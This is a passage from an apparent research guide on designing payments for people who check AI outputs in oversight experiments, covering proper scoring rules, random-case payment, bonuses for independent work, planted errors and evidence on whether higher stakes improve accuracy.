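The last rule in the table is the one that passed the earnings check in the pilot example. The supervisor earns 80 pence for catching an error and nothing for missing one, so *M* is 80. They earn 20 pence for accepting a correct answer and lose 10 for a false alarm, so *A* is 30. The supervisor should therefore reject any answer with more than a 27% (30/110) chance of being wrong. To model a job in which a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the researcher can set *M* at ten times *A*, which lowers the threshold to 9%.

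A penalty doesn't necessarily make people more suspicious. Another study in the review paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. Both kinds of mistake cost 7 cents, so the threshold stays at one half, as it would with a 7-cent reward and no penalty. Participants may still take more care, because people tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining the same amount. Kaur and colleagues warn that heavy penalties may also put people off taking part. Since researchers can't realistically collect debts from participants, penalties have to come out of a starting balance, and they stop working once it is gone.

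Separate prices are the best choice for most oversight experiments. Their main drawback is that detection rates from studies with different prices aren't directly comparable, because the prices change how readily people object. Researchers should therefore publish the prices with the results.

### Paying for probabilities

Privately asking supervisors how likely each answer is to be wrong helps measure willingness, but some ways of paying for these probabilities reward false reports.

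The obvious rule, which pays in proportion to the probability a participant gave to what turned out to be true, rewards people for overstating their confidence. Suppose a participant who reports a probability *r* that an answer is wrong earns £*r* if it is wrong and £(1 − *r*) if it is right. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 earns 58 pence on average by reporting 0.7 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 70 pence by reporting 1.0. Under this linear rule, anyone who thinks the answer is more likely wrong than right earns the most on average by reporting 1.0.

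A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting the true belief gives the highest expected score. The oldest is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It deducts the square of the error, paying £[1 − (1 − *r*)²] if the answer is wrong and £(1 − *r*²) if it is right. For someone with belief *p*, the expected payment is

*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

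Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *r* equals *p*.

This holds for people who care only about their average earnings. A cautious participant may prefer a safer payment and report something closer to 0.5, because a report of 0.5 pays 75 pence whether the answer is right or wrong. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, avoid this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins if their squared error is smaller than that number. A report of *r* therefore wins with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the answer is wrong and 1 − *r*² if it is right. Because the only outcomes are winning the prize or getting nothing, cautious and risk-seeking participants both want the highest overall chance of winning. The formula above gives that chance, which is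 highest for an honest report, so both should report honestly.

The table shows the chances for a supervisor who believes that an answer has a 0.7 probability of being wrong.

| Report | Chance of winning if the answer is wrong | Chance of winning if it is right | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 78% |
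| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Honest reporting gives the supervisor the best chance of winning, but only by a small margin. If a supervisor's true belief is 0.7, reporting 0.6 instead lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents if the prize is $8. If the researcher scores only one of 20 reports, the expected loss per report is less than half a cent. But the lower report raises the chance of winning from 51% to 64% if the supervisor is mistaken. A supervisor who wants protection against being mistaken can therefore get a lot of it while giving up almost nothing in expected earnings.

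The proof also assumes that participants multiply their own probabilities for the answer by the odds in the lottery, which Healy and Kagel call subjective-objective reduction. People who don't do this may see only that reporting 0.5 guarantees a 75% chance of winning.

### When explaining the incentives makes reports worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule works in practice. They showed students in Pittsburgh the chance, such as 20%, that a computer would choose a red urn rather than a blue one. The students' first task in each round was to report that chance. All participants learned that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning the $8 prize, but only some saw the exact chance of winning for each possible report.

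Participants who saw the numbers gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. The gap was wider when the true chance was not 50%, at 52.8% compared with 20.3%. Among participants who saw the numbers, more than half of these false reports were between the true chance and 50%. One participant said reporting 50% was attractive because "you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways".

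Variations on the experiment suggest that the incentives themselves were largely responsible:

- A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports from 52.8% to 39.8% when the true chance wasn't 50%. Difficulty with the arithmetic therefore explains only part of the problem.
- Participants who began without the numbers but saw their chances of winning after each round started at 21.7% false reports and reached 34.1% by the last two rounds.
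- A verbal description of the procedure, with no numbers, produced 24.5%.
- Another 162 people chose directly between pairs of lottery tickets with the same odds as the rule, without any mention of beliefs. Most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance.

The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men were more confident than women of having come first in an adding contest. After adjusting for performance, the gap in confidence was 15 percentage points when participants weren't shown the payment numbers, but 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero when they were. In an oversight study, researchers could similarly mistake a supervisor's unwillingness to object for doubt. If a supervisor accepts an answer despite being 95% sure it is wrong, and the payment rule draws their report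 down to 70%, they will seem to have been less sure than they were.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards the centre. New experiments have given less support to this finding. Healy and John Kagel had pairs of students agree on a single report through a chat window, then read the chats for signs of deliberate misreporting. Of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule, at most two discussed reporting something they didn't believe. When students answered alone, those who saw the binarized rule's numbers did slightly better than those who didn't on a question with the answer 60% (96.6% correct against 92.1%), and worse on one with the answer 50% (84.8% against 93.7%). A further online experiment, with about 100 participants per version, also failed to reproduce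 the Pittsburgh result.

Healy suspects that the screen used in the Pittsburgh experiment caused some of the trouble. Participants there moved a slider, which makes exact answers harder to give, and watched the payoffs change as they moved it. Healy's participants typed a number. The experiments also differed in their participants and instructions, so the cause remains uncertain.

Healy and Kagel's most revealing test used the linear rule, which pays people to exaggerate, but hardly anyone took advantage of it. Among more than 30 participants, only one mentioned the possibility in the chat, and their partner dismissed it. This is reassuring about people's honesty, but it undermines both the case for proper scoring rules and the case against them. If people report honestly even when they could earn more by lying, a proper scoring rule can't be the main reason for their honesty.

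Online studies have found similar results. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and another incentive-compatible method with asking people without paying for accuracy. Both paid methods took more mental effort. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from their research centre, neither made reports more accurate on average, and the binarized rule led to larger systematic errors than unpaid asking. Danz and colleagues cite older experiments in which paying for beliefs improved them, so it is too early to conclude that payment never helps. Banko-Ferran and colleagues tested induced beliefs, which are beliefs about probabilities set by the researchers. Deciding whether an AI's legal advice is wrong takes more work, which people may not do unless they are paid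 for accuracy.

### Simpler ways to ask

Healy prefers a price list. Each of its 100 rows offers a choice between £8 if the AI's answer is wrong and a stated chance of winning £8, from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who thinks the answer has a 70% chance of being wrong should bet that it is wrong up to row 70 and take the stated chance after that. They type in 70, the computer fills in their choices, and one row drawn at random determines the payment. Reporting 60 would give them the worse option in rows 61 to 69. They can see this by comparing the two options in each row, without multiplying any probabilities.

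The list relies on weaker assumptions than the binarized rule, but it penalizes misreporting even less. Misreporting by ten points lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point, compared with a full point under the binarized rule. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a web page of ready-made examples, Healy recommends explaining the list in the opening instructions or in an optional window and leaving it off the screen where people answer.

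Danz and colleagues instead suggest asking for less precision and making the incentives starker. Suppose the researcher only needs to know whether the supervisor was at least 80% sure that an answer was wrong. The supervisor can choose between receiving £5 if the answer is wrong and an 80% chance of £5. Someone who is 95% sure gives up 15 percentage points of winning chance by choosing the lottery. Under the binarized rule, reporting 80% instead of 95% would reduce their winning chance by only 2.25 points. The researcher loses detail, but one or two well-placed cut-offs are enough to distinguish a supervisor who strongly suspected an error from one who noticed nothing.

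To measure overconfidence, the researcher can ask supervisors at the end how many errors they think they caught and pay £1 for a guess within one of the correct number. Healy recommends this kind of payment for guesses about numbers, because giving people an incentive to report their average expectation truthfully requires additional assumptions. This guess shows the range supervisors consider most likely, which may differ from their average expectation.

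### Paying for one case chosen at random

Paying for every case can make one verdict depend on another. Suppose two of the AI's answers rely on the same date, and the supervisor thinks the date is 60% likely to be right. If each correct verdict earns a payment, accepting both answers gives a 60% chance of two payments and a 40% chance of none. Accepting one and rejecting the other guarantees exactly one payment. A cautious supervisor may therefore give contradictory verdicts, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the supervisor saw a difference between the answers.

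The usual solution is to pay for only one judgement, which a computer picks at random after the supervisor has finished. Accepting both answers then gives a 60% chance that the paid judgement is right, while accepting one and rejecting the other gives 50%. So the supervisor does best by judging each answer as if it were the only one.

*Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) shows that paying for one randomly drawn case is incentive-compatible as long as people respect statewise monotonicity. Suppose one verdict in a set is replaced with a verdict the supervisor prefers. The supervisor is better off if the computer draws that case, and nothing changes if it draws another. Monotonicity means that they prefer the new set. If researchers assume only this, paying for one random case is essentially the only incentive-compatible method. Paying for every case requires a different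 assumption, that combining the best option from each task also gives the best overall package, which the two contradictory verdicts violate.

Some people violate monotonicity. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, about half of the participants who disliked unknown odds treated all their choices as one problem, using the random draw as insurance. Supervisors usually face unknown odds too. Brown and Healy found in *Separated Decisions* that random payment failed when people saw all the rows of a price list together but worked when they saw each choice separately. An oversight experiment should therefore put each case on its own screen.

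The theorem also doesn't cover effort. A supervisor who checks 20 answers has to work on all 20, although only one will determine the payment. To keep the average reward at 25 pence per correct verdict, the researcher has to offer £5 if the selected verdict is correct, and participants may not value a one-in-twenty chance of £5 as highly as 25 pence. Kaur and colleagues classify this method as a luck-based bonus and warn that random bonuses may discourage people who perform well. The warning applies more strongly to a raffle that ignores performance than to this method, which gives someone who gets 18 of 20 verdicts right a 90% chance of being paid.

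If each verdict is worth only pennies, paying for all of them is usually better because it is easier to understand and few people will bother to hedge over such small sums. Paying for a random selection of judgements is more useful when the prizes are large or when supervisors give both a verdict and a probability for the same answer. If both were paid, someone could accept the answer and report a high probability of error as insurance. Danz and colleagues had participants make three reports in each of ten rounds and paid for one report from each of two rounds.

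### Telling participants how they will be paid

Only five of the 97 studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed discussed how researchers explained the pay to participants. One of the five had a tutorial that explained the reward for honest estimates, followed by a test of whether participants understood it. Pay is salient only if participants understand it. A good test includes questions about particular cases, such as what someone earns for rejecting a correct answer, and whether checking carefully pays more than accepting everything.

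Complicated payment rules cause more people to fail. In Healy's online experiment, 98% of participants passed a three-question test when the instructions gave no details of the payment rule. With the binarized rule, 95% passed when only the instructions gave the details, and 86% passed when the decision screen showed them too. Excluding everyone who fails would remove more people from some groups than from others, so the remaining groups might differ in ability. It is safer to explain the mistake, let people try again and keep them in the main analysis.

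The explanation also has to be true. Kaur and colleagues describe a study in which participants were told that at least the top 50% would receive a $2 bonus for the thoroughness of their evaluations, but everyone received it. The statement was literally accurate and nobody lost money, but participants had good reason to think that the bonus depended on their work.

Experimental economists have a strict norm against deception, and the journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider papers that use it. The norm is partly ethical, but deception also weakens later experiments. People on recruitment websites take part in many studies, and those who learn that researchers lie about how they pay have less reason to respond to the payment rules in the next study.

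Researchers can leave details out without lying. The Pittsburgh participants who didn't see the numbers were still told, truthfully, that honest reporting would maximize their chance of winning, and were offered an explanation of the exact rule at the end. Only one of the 60 asked for it. A researcher using the linear rule could not truthfully tell participants the same thing. Danz and colleagues are still uncomfortable with hiding a rule that does reward honesty, because incentives are meant to give people a reason to be honest, and an incentive that works only when nobody examines it closely doesn't give them one.

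## Paying for effort when the AI is usually right

A payment rule can reward honest verdicts and still leave supervisors better off not checking. When the AI is usually right, accepting everything it produces earns nearly as much as careful work and takes no effort.

### Why overreliance can be rational

Holstein and colleagues, who studied bonuses with distorted photographs, start from a model that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. For each case, the supervisor either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving takes effort worth λ whatever the outcome. If the AI is right with probability *P*(AI) and the supervisor with probability *P*(human), accepting is at least as good as solving when

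*P*(AI)γ − [1 − *P*(AI)]β ≥ *P*(human)γ − [1 − *P*(human)]β − λ.

Collecting terms gives

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a right answer earns 20 pence, a wrong one costs 5 pence, and solving a case takes effort worth 5 pence. The last term is then 5/25, or 0.2. A supervisor who would be right 85% of the time should therefore accept answers from any AI that is right at least 65% of the time. If the AI is right 70% of the time, accepting earns 12.5 pence on average. Solving earns 16.25 pence on average, but only 11.25 after subtracting the effort.

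This supervisor gives up 15 percentage points of accuracy by accepting. That is overreliance, since their own judgement would have been more accurate, but accepting still leaves them better off. More information about the AI wouldn't change their choice, because the supervisor in the model already knows both probabilities, but higher stakes could. If a right answer were worth £1 more than a wrong one instead of 25 pence more, the supervisor would accept answers only from an AI that was right at least 80% of the time.

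Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, for right answers that the supervisor reaches independently. The condition for accepting becomes

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) + [θ*P*(human) − λ]/(γ + β).

A bonus of λ/*P*(human), which is 5.9 pence in the example, makes the last term zero, so the supervisor accepts exactly when the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are. A bonus of 10 pence would raise the threshold to 99%, so the supervisor would override an AI that was right 98% of the time. Setting the right bonus therefore requires knowing the person's effort cost and ability, which vary across people and cases.

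### Rare errors and the contracting paradox

In most oversight, supervisors check the AI's answer instead of starting again, and a check that finds nothing leaves that answer in place. Suppose a check costs *c* in effort and catches and fixes a share *d* of errors, which occur at rate *e*. Checking raises the chance of a correct result by *ed*. If each correct result pays *R*, checking is worthwhile only when *Red* is at least *c*, or

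*R* ≥ *c*/(*ed*).

The table shows what this means when a check costs 10 pence and catches half of the errors.

| AI's error rate | Smallest reward per correct result | Errors caught in 100 cases | Total pay for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | £0.80 | 12.5 | £70 |
| 10% | £2 | 5 | £190 |
| 1% | £20 | 0.5 | £1,990 |

Checking 100 cases takes £10 worth of effort in every row. At a 1% error rate, nearly all of the £1,990 is paid for answers that the AI got right by itself. A penalty for wrong results could replace part of the reward, because a right result only has to leave the participant £20 better off than a wrong one. But participants in an online study can't realistically lose that much on a single case.

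In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, they argue that even when people and AI together would produce the best results, a firm may rationally delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI and tolerate occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

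The paradox is weaker when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. If an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, all among 40 cases of a recognizable type, the error rate in those 40 is 25%. A reward of 80 pence is then enough to make checking them worthwhile, and nobody has to check the rest. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also recommends making inspection quicker and easier. This helps because, under the formula, halving the cost of a check halves the reward it requires.

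Supervisors act on what they believe the AI's error rate is, and they may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's capability affect their effort. In the 1% example, a supervisor who thought the AI was wrong 5% of the time would check for £4 instead of £20. Researchers who compare payment rules therefore need to know what participants believe about the AI.

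Small differences in skill can also produce large differences in effort. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a correct result pays £1.50 and a check still costs 10 pence. Checking is then worthwhile for anyone who would catch at least two-thirds of the errors. A supervisor who would catch 70% should check every case, while one who would catch 60% should check none, so the first will detect 70% of the errors and the second will detect none.

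Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, prove a more general version, in which workers choose how carefully to check and whether to use the AI at all. Workers who hand a task to the AI do best not to check its work if their checking skill is below a certain level. This result doesn't depend on bias, because the workers in the model reason perfectly. In an experiment, an average detection rate of 35% could therefore mean that half of the supervisors checked properly and half didn't look. Researchers should report how checking times vary between supervisors as well as the average.

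### Paying for audits and planted errors

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem affects every payment rule based only on whether final answers are correct. If pay is proportional to the number of correct answers, the expected payment needed to keep people checking grows at least as fast as 1/*e*. More elaborate formulas may slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

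Random audits of ordinary cases don't solve this. They save the researcher from verifying every answer, but if only one case in ten counts towards pay, the reward in the 1% example has to rise from £20 to £200.

Experimenters usually know whether the AI's original answer was wrong, as well as whether the final answer was right, so they can pay only for corrections. A supervisor who earns £20 for each error caught, and nothing for other cases, has the same reason to check as one who earns £20 for every correct result. If the AI has a 1% chance of being wrong on each case and checking catches half of its errors, the researcher pays only £10 per 100 cases on average. The rule needs a penalty for false alarms, or supervisors could flag everything. It also makes earnings depend heavily on luck. Under the same assumptions, someone who checks 100 cases has only about a 39% chance of earning anything,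 and many people will not work hard for those odds.

Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors to make the reward more frequent. The AI gives a deliberately wrong answer in a share ρ of cases, and the supervisor earns a bonus for each one they correct. Because supervisors can't tell which cases have planted errors, they have to check every case. In the running example, the bonus has to be at least *c*/(ρ*d*). If the researcher plants errors in 10% of cases, the minimum is £2 per correction, or £10 per 100 cases on average, however reliable the AI is.

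The scheme assumes that the researcher knows the right answers to the planted cases and that supervisors can't recognize these cases without checking. Yin and colleagues recommend creating them by altering the AI's outputs or reusing mistakes that people corrected earlier. The scheme also assumes that supervisors know how often planted errors occur and respond rationally to the bonus. The model treats all supervisors as equally able and leaves out false alarms, which a real experiment would have to penalize.

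Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data with simulated workers who followed the model's assumptions. It cost about 70–80% less than other methods for equally precise estimates of the same quantities, but the simulations can't show how real supervisors would respond.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. Because people miss rare targets more often (the low-prevalence effect), detection rates will probably be higher than they would be at the AI's natural error rate. A researcher who wants to measure performance at a 1% error rate can keep planted errors that rare and offer a larger bonus, but this makes the payment a lottery again.

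Sometimes there is no right answer to pay for, such as when annotators judge which of two chatbot replies is better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse bonuses that depend on testing a sample of these judgements. A company can compare the sample with an expert's judgements, which assumes that careful annotators will mostly share the expert's preferences. It can also show annotators the same item twice and pay them for being consistent. This works if careful annotators nearly always repeat their answer and careless ones answer at random.

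In oversight, however, carelessness usually means accepting the AI's answer, and someone who accepts everything unread is perfectly consistent. Paying supervisors for agreeing with one another has the same weakness. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which scores how well one person's answers predict other people's after accounting for an outside source of information such as an AI's answer. Copying the AI should then earn no credit, but several people who make the same mistake may still earn credit for it.

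### A bonus for working independently

Holstein and colleagues tested their proposal by paying participants for a visible action, choosing to solve a case without the AI. The 180 participants, 60 in each of three groups, had five minutes to label up to 30 photographs. The first screen for each photograph showed the image, the AI's label and its confidence. Participants could accept the label or move to a second screen, where the AI's label disappeared and they chose from 16 categories. The researchers picked ten photographs on which the AI tended to do better than people, ten on which people tended to do better, and ten on which the two performed similarly.

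Everyone received £1 and could earn up to £1.80 more. The first group earned 6 pence per correct label. The second earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had chosen to solve the case. The third earned 3 pence, plus a 6 pence bonus for solving, but only when the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| Result | No bonus | Bonus on every case | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
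| Accepted the AI's label without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct labels where people tended to do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses had a large effect on which button people pressed, and participants paid close attention to which cases carried one. In the third group, they accepted the AI's label on 10.1% of the cases with a bonus and 45.2% of those without.

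The effect on accuracy is doubtful. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, a difference would normally have to be roughly four times as large to be distinguishable from chance. The third group's gain of over seven percentage points on photographs where people tended to do better is more promising, but it isn't conclusive by the same standard.

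Many participants seem to have claimed the bonus while still using the AI's answer. One wrote that they would tend to solve the task themselves to get the bonus even if the AI was right. The copying figures probably overstate how often this happened, because someone who identifies a photograph correctly will match a correct AI without copying it. But on the photographs where the AI tended to do better, offering the bonus on every case cut acceptance from 73.4% to 29.7%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 81.4% to 84.1%. Accuracy would probably have fallen if people had stopped using the AI's labels.

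The bonus on every case was also too generous. Holstein and colleagues set it so that accepting everything and solving everything would both earn about 45 pence. They assumed that people would need 20 seconds to solve each photograph and get half of them right. Participants in this group chose to solve nearly nine cases in ten and still averaged about 11 seconds per photograph. At that speed, solving everything would earn about 80 pence, even with only half the labels correct. A pilot that timed people under the bonus could have revealed this.

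Paying the bonus only when the AI is unsure is a sensible way to direct effort, provided the AI's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it is right as often as its confidence implies. But this gives supervisors no extra reason to check confident answers. A researcher who wants to measure whether people catch an AI's confident mistakes should pay them directly for catching those mistakes.

### How effort changes with the AI's confidence

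A much larger experiment shows how people divide their effort when the chance of an error varies from case to case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) recruited 1,501 people through Prolific in July 2024 and asked each to assess 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. They could also use a linked Google search and other sources before reporting their own probability. The researchers counted any answer above 50% as a verdict of "true".

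The researchers had calibrated the AI's probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true, and they explained this to participants. Each correct verdict paid 35 cents. Participants could also win $20 in a lottery, and a proper scoring rule gave them better odds the more accurate their probabilities were. The researchers measured effort by the time spent on each statement, whether the participant clicked the search link, and whether they said they had used an outside source. Participants spent an average of 46.8 seconds on each statement, clicked the link for 36.0% of statements, and reported using outside sources for 63.7%.

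Participants gave the correct verdict 73.5% of the time, almost exactly the 73.3% they would have scored by following the AI. But the two accuracy rates differ greatly at some values of *x*, the probability the AI gives that the statement is true. The researchers use *V*(*x*) for the share of verdicts that people get right at a given *x*. People who followed the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.

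| AI's probability that the statement is true | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy from following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People improved on the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow it.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave 50%. The payment rule broadly encouraged this. If we ignore the lottery, a check that always reveals the truth is worth 17.5 cents at 50%, 3.5 cents at 90% and nothing at 100%. But participants still spent more than half as long on the statements where checking had no expected value, presumably in part because they had to read the statement and move the slider.

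The drop in effort explains little of the lost accuracy. In a second stage, each participant saw the AI's probability for some statements but not for others. Seeing it reduced the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the use of outside sources from 69.4% to 63.0% of statements. Both drops are much smaller than the nearly 40% Dell'Acqua found in an experiment with recruiters. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort made people's own information noticeably worse only for statements the AI rated as probably false.

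Overconfidence was the larger problem. In the first stage, 29% of the statements participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would add only 0.1. By contrast, professional radiologists in the team's earlier work gave the AI's information too little weight, so the balance between the two errors may depend on expertise.

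The acceptance condition predicts that people will accept too readily to save effort, but these participants overrode the AI too often on confident cases. A bonus for independent work would probably have made that worse. A researcher needs to find out whether supervisors accept or override too often before paying them to change.

### Testing predictions about who should decide

Agarwal and colleagues then used *V* to predict how well different ways of dividing the work would perform. They assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI arrived at it or how the researcher revealed it. Under that assumption, the measured curve is enough to predict the accuracy of an untested arrangement.

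In September 2024, new participants each assessed 40 statements in random order, eight under each of five arrangements. In the two arrangements with automation, the AI decided the cases it was confident about by itself.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
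| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The prediction for people working without the AI was slightly too low, probably because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be easy for people. The best arrangement of people and AI beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Nearly all of that gain came from choosing which cases to give people. Showing them the AI's probability on those cases added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

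The ranking weights both kinds of mistake equally, and nobody reviews the AI's confident answers in the two arrangements with automation. So those arrangements may not suit a job where a confident mistake could be disastrous.

The study varied the chance of an error within each session by telling participants the AI's probability for every case. This is its most useful feature for designing experiments, because it lets researchers measure the same people's effort and accuracy at many error rates. The method needs calibrated probabilities, though, and it measures how people respond to a stated risk. Supervisors who know only that an AI is usually right may behave differently.

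In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model with web access. It classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. If people still responded to stated probabilities as they did in 2024, the best arrangement would give them 13.9% of the cases and raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people instead decided every case while seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

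The calculation also exposed a problem with any payment for catching rare errors, which is that many of the apparent errors can be faults in the labels. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes by hand, 12 came from an incorrect or ambiguous label in the database and only eight were real errors. A bonus based on those labels would have rewarded supervisors for rejecting correct answers and penalized them for accepting them. As an AI improves, labeling mistakes make up a growing share of its apparent errors, so experts should recheck every case where the AI's answer differs from the label before anyone's pay depends on it.

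Agarwal and colleagues paid 35 cents for every correct verdict. Their results show how effort changes with the chance of an error, but not whether a larger reward would have kept people checking when that chance was small.

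## Whether higher pay improves supervision

A larger reward for accuracy can make people work longer without making them more accurate. Economists have found this on many tasks, and most of the few experiments on supervising AI have had similar results.

### Stakes and performance in other tasks

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. But higher pay often helped on judgement tasks where more effort leads to better answers, and it usually made performance less variable.

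The effect of pay on variability matters for oversight because an average can hide a few supervisors who barely check the AI's work. Suppose nine supervisors in ten catch half the errors and the tenth catches none. A bonus that brings the tenth up to the others' standard raises the overall detection rate only from 45% to 50%. A small study could easily miss that change, even though it means that no supervisor is still missing every error. Researchers should therefore compare the spread of scores at each pay level as well as the average.

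Earlier work on reasoning errors had mostly compared no pay with small sums, so people might still have reasoned better with a lot of money at stake. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions without a bonus, then two of a different kind with a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130) if a randomly chosen answer was correct. The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

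The questions were standard tests of reasoning. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. People are tempted to answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. In another, people estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer when the disease is rare. In the card puzzle, they choose which cards to turn over to find out whether somebody has broken a rule.

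| Task | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus (percentage points) | Largest gain the data allow (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball questions | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Rare events, stated as percentages | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Rare events, stated as counts with a diagram | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Card puzzle about numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Card puzzle about under-age drinking | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

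The last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Only the gain on the bat-and-ball questions was statistically significant. In another task, irrelevant numbers biased people's estimates just as strongly when the bonus was large.

The students did try harder for the large bonus, taking 39% longer to answer. But an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Enke and colleagues suggest that solving most of these problems requires looking at them in the right way, which effort alone doesn't make people do. The bat-and-ball questions are different because anyone who doubts the tempting answer can add up the prices and see that it is wrong. By the same reasoning, higher pay should help supervisors most with errors they can find by checking again, such as a total that doesn't add up, and least with errors they lack the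 concepts to recognize.

Experts had expected the bonuses to have a larger effect. Before seeing the results, 68 forecasters, mostly experimental economists, predicted that the small bonus would improve performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%.

Professionals might respond to money differently from students. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments* (Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues, 2020) used four standard tests of risk-taking with 838 private investors, 251 professional investors and 638 students. Some received only a flat fee, while others could also win money depending on their choices. The chance to win money made no systematic difference to risk-taking in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the other two, students and professionals became slightly more cautious on one of the tests. Paying for choices also made no systematic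 difference to how long people spent on the tests, how often they dropped out or how consistently they chose.

Choices between gambles have no correct answer, so this experiment can't show whether money improves accuracy. Its results offer some reassurance to researchers who can't match what professionals normally earn, but finding a mistake in an AI's work takes more effort than choosing a gamble.

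### Bonuses for checking an AI's work

In their study of fact-checking, Jain and colleagues tested a bonus equal to raters' hourly rate, paid to those who judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, raters working without its help scored 67.3% with no bonus on offer and 68.9% with one.

That difference is not statistically significant, but the study doesn't rule out a useful effect, since the published standard error implies a range from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about eight. On the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, which were also harder for people, the bonus raised unaided accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. This increase was only just significant (*p* = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons, so it needs replicating.

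The bonus also rewarded small improvements only weakly, as threshold bonuses often do. Suppose a rater judges 14 sentences, about the average for an hour, and has a 68% chance of judging each one correctly. The rater then has roughly a 13% chance of reaching the 80% target. Improving to 73% accuracy raises that chance to about 23%, which increases expected pay by only about a tenth of an hour's pay.

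The kind of assistance raters got from the fact-checker mattered more than a bonus. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance, each with a separate group of raters, and the groups averaged about 72 people. The table shows the results for four of these forms when raters had no bonus.

| What raters saw from the fact-checker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
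| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
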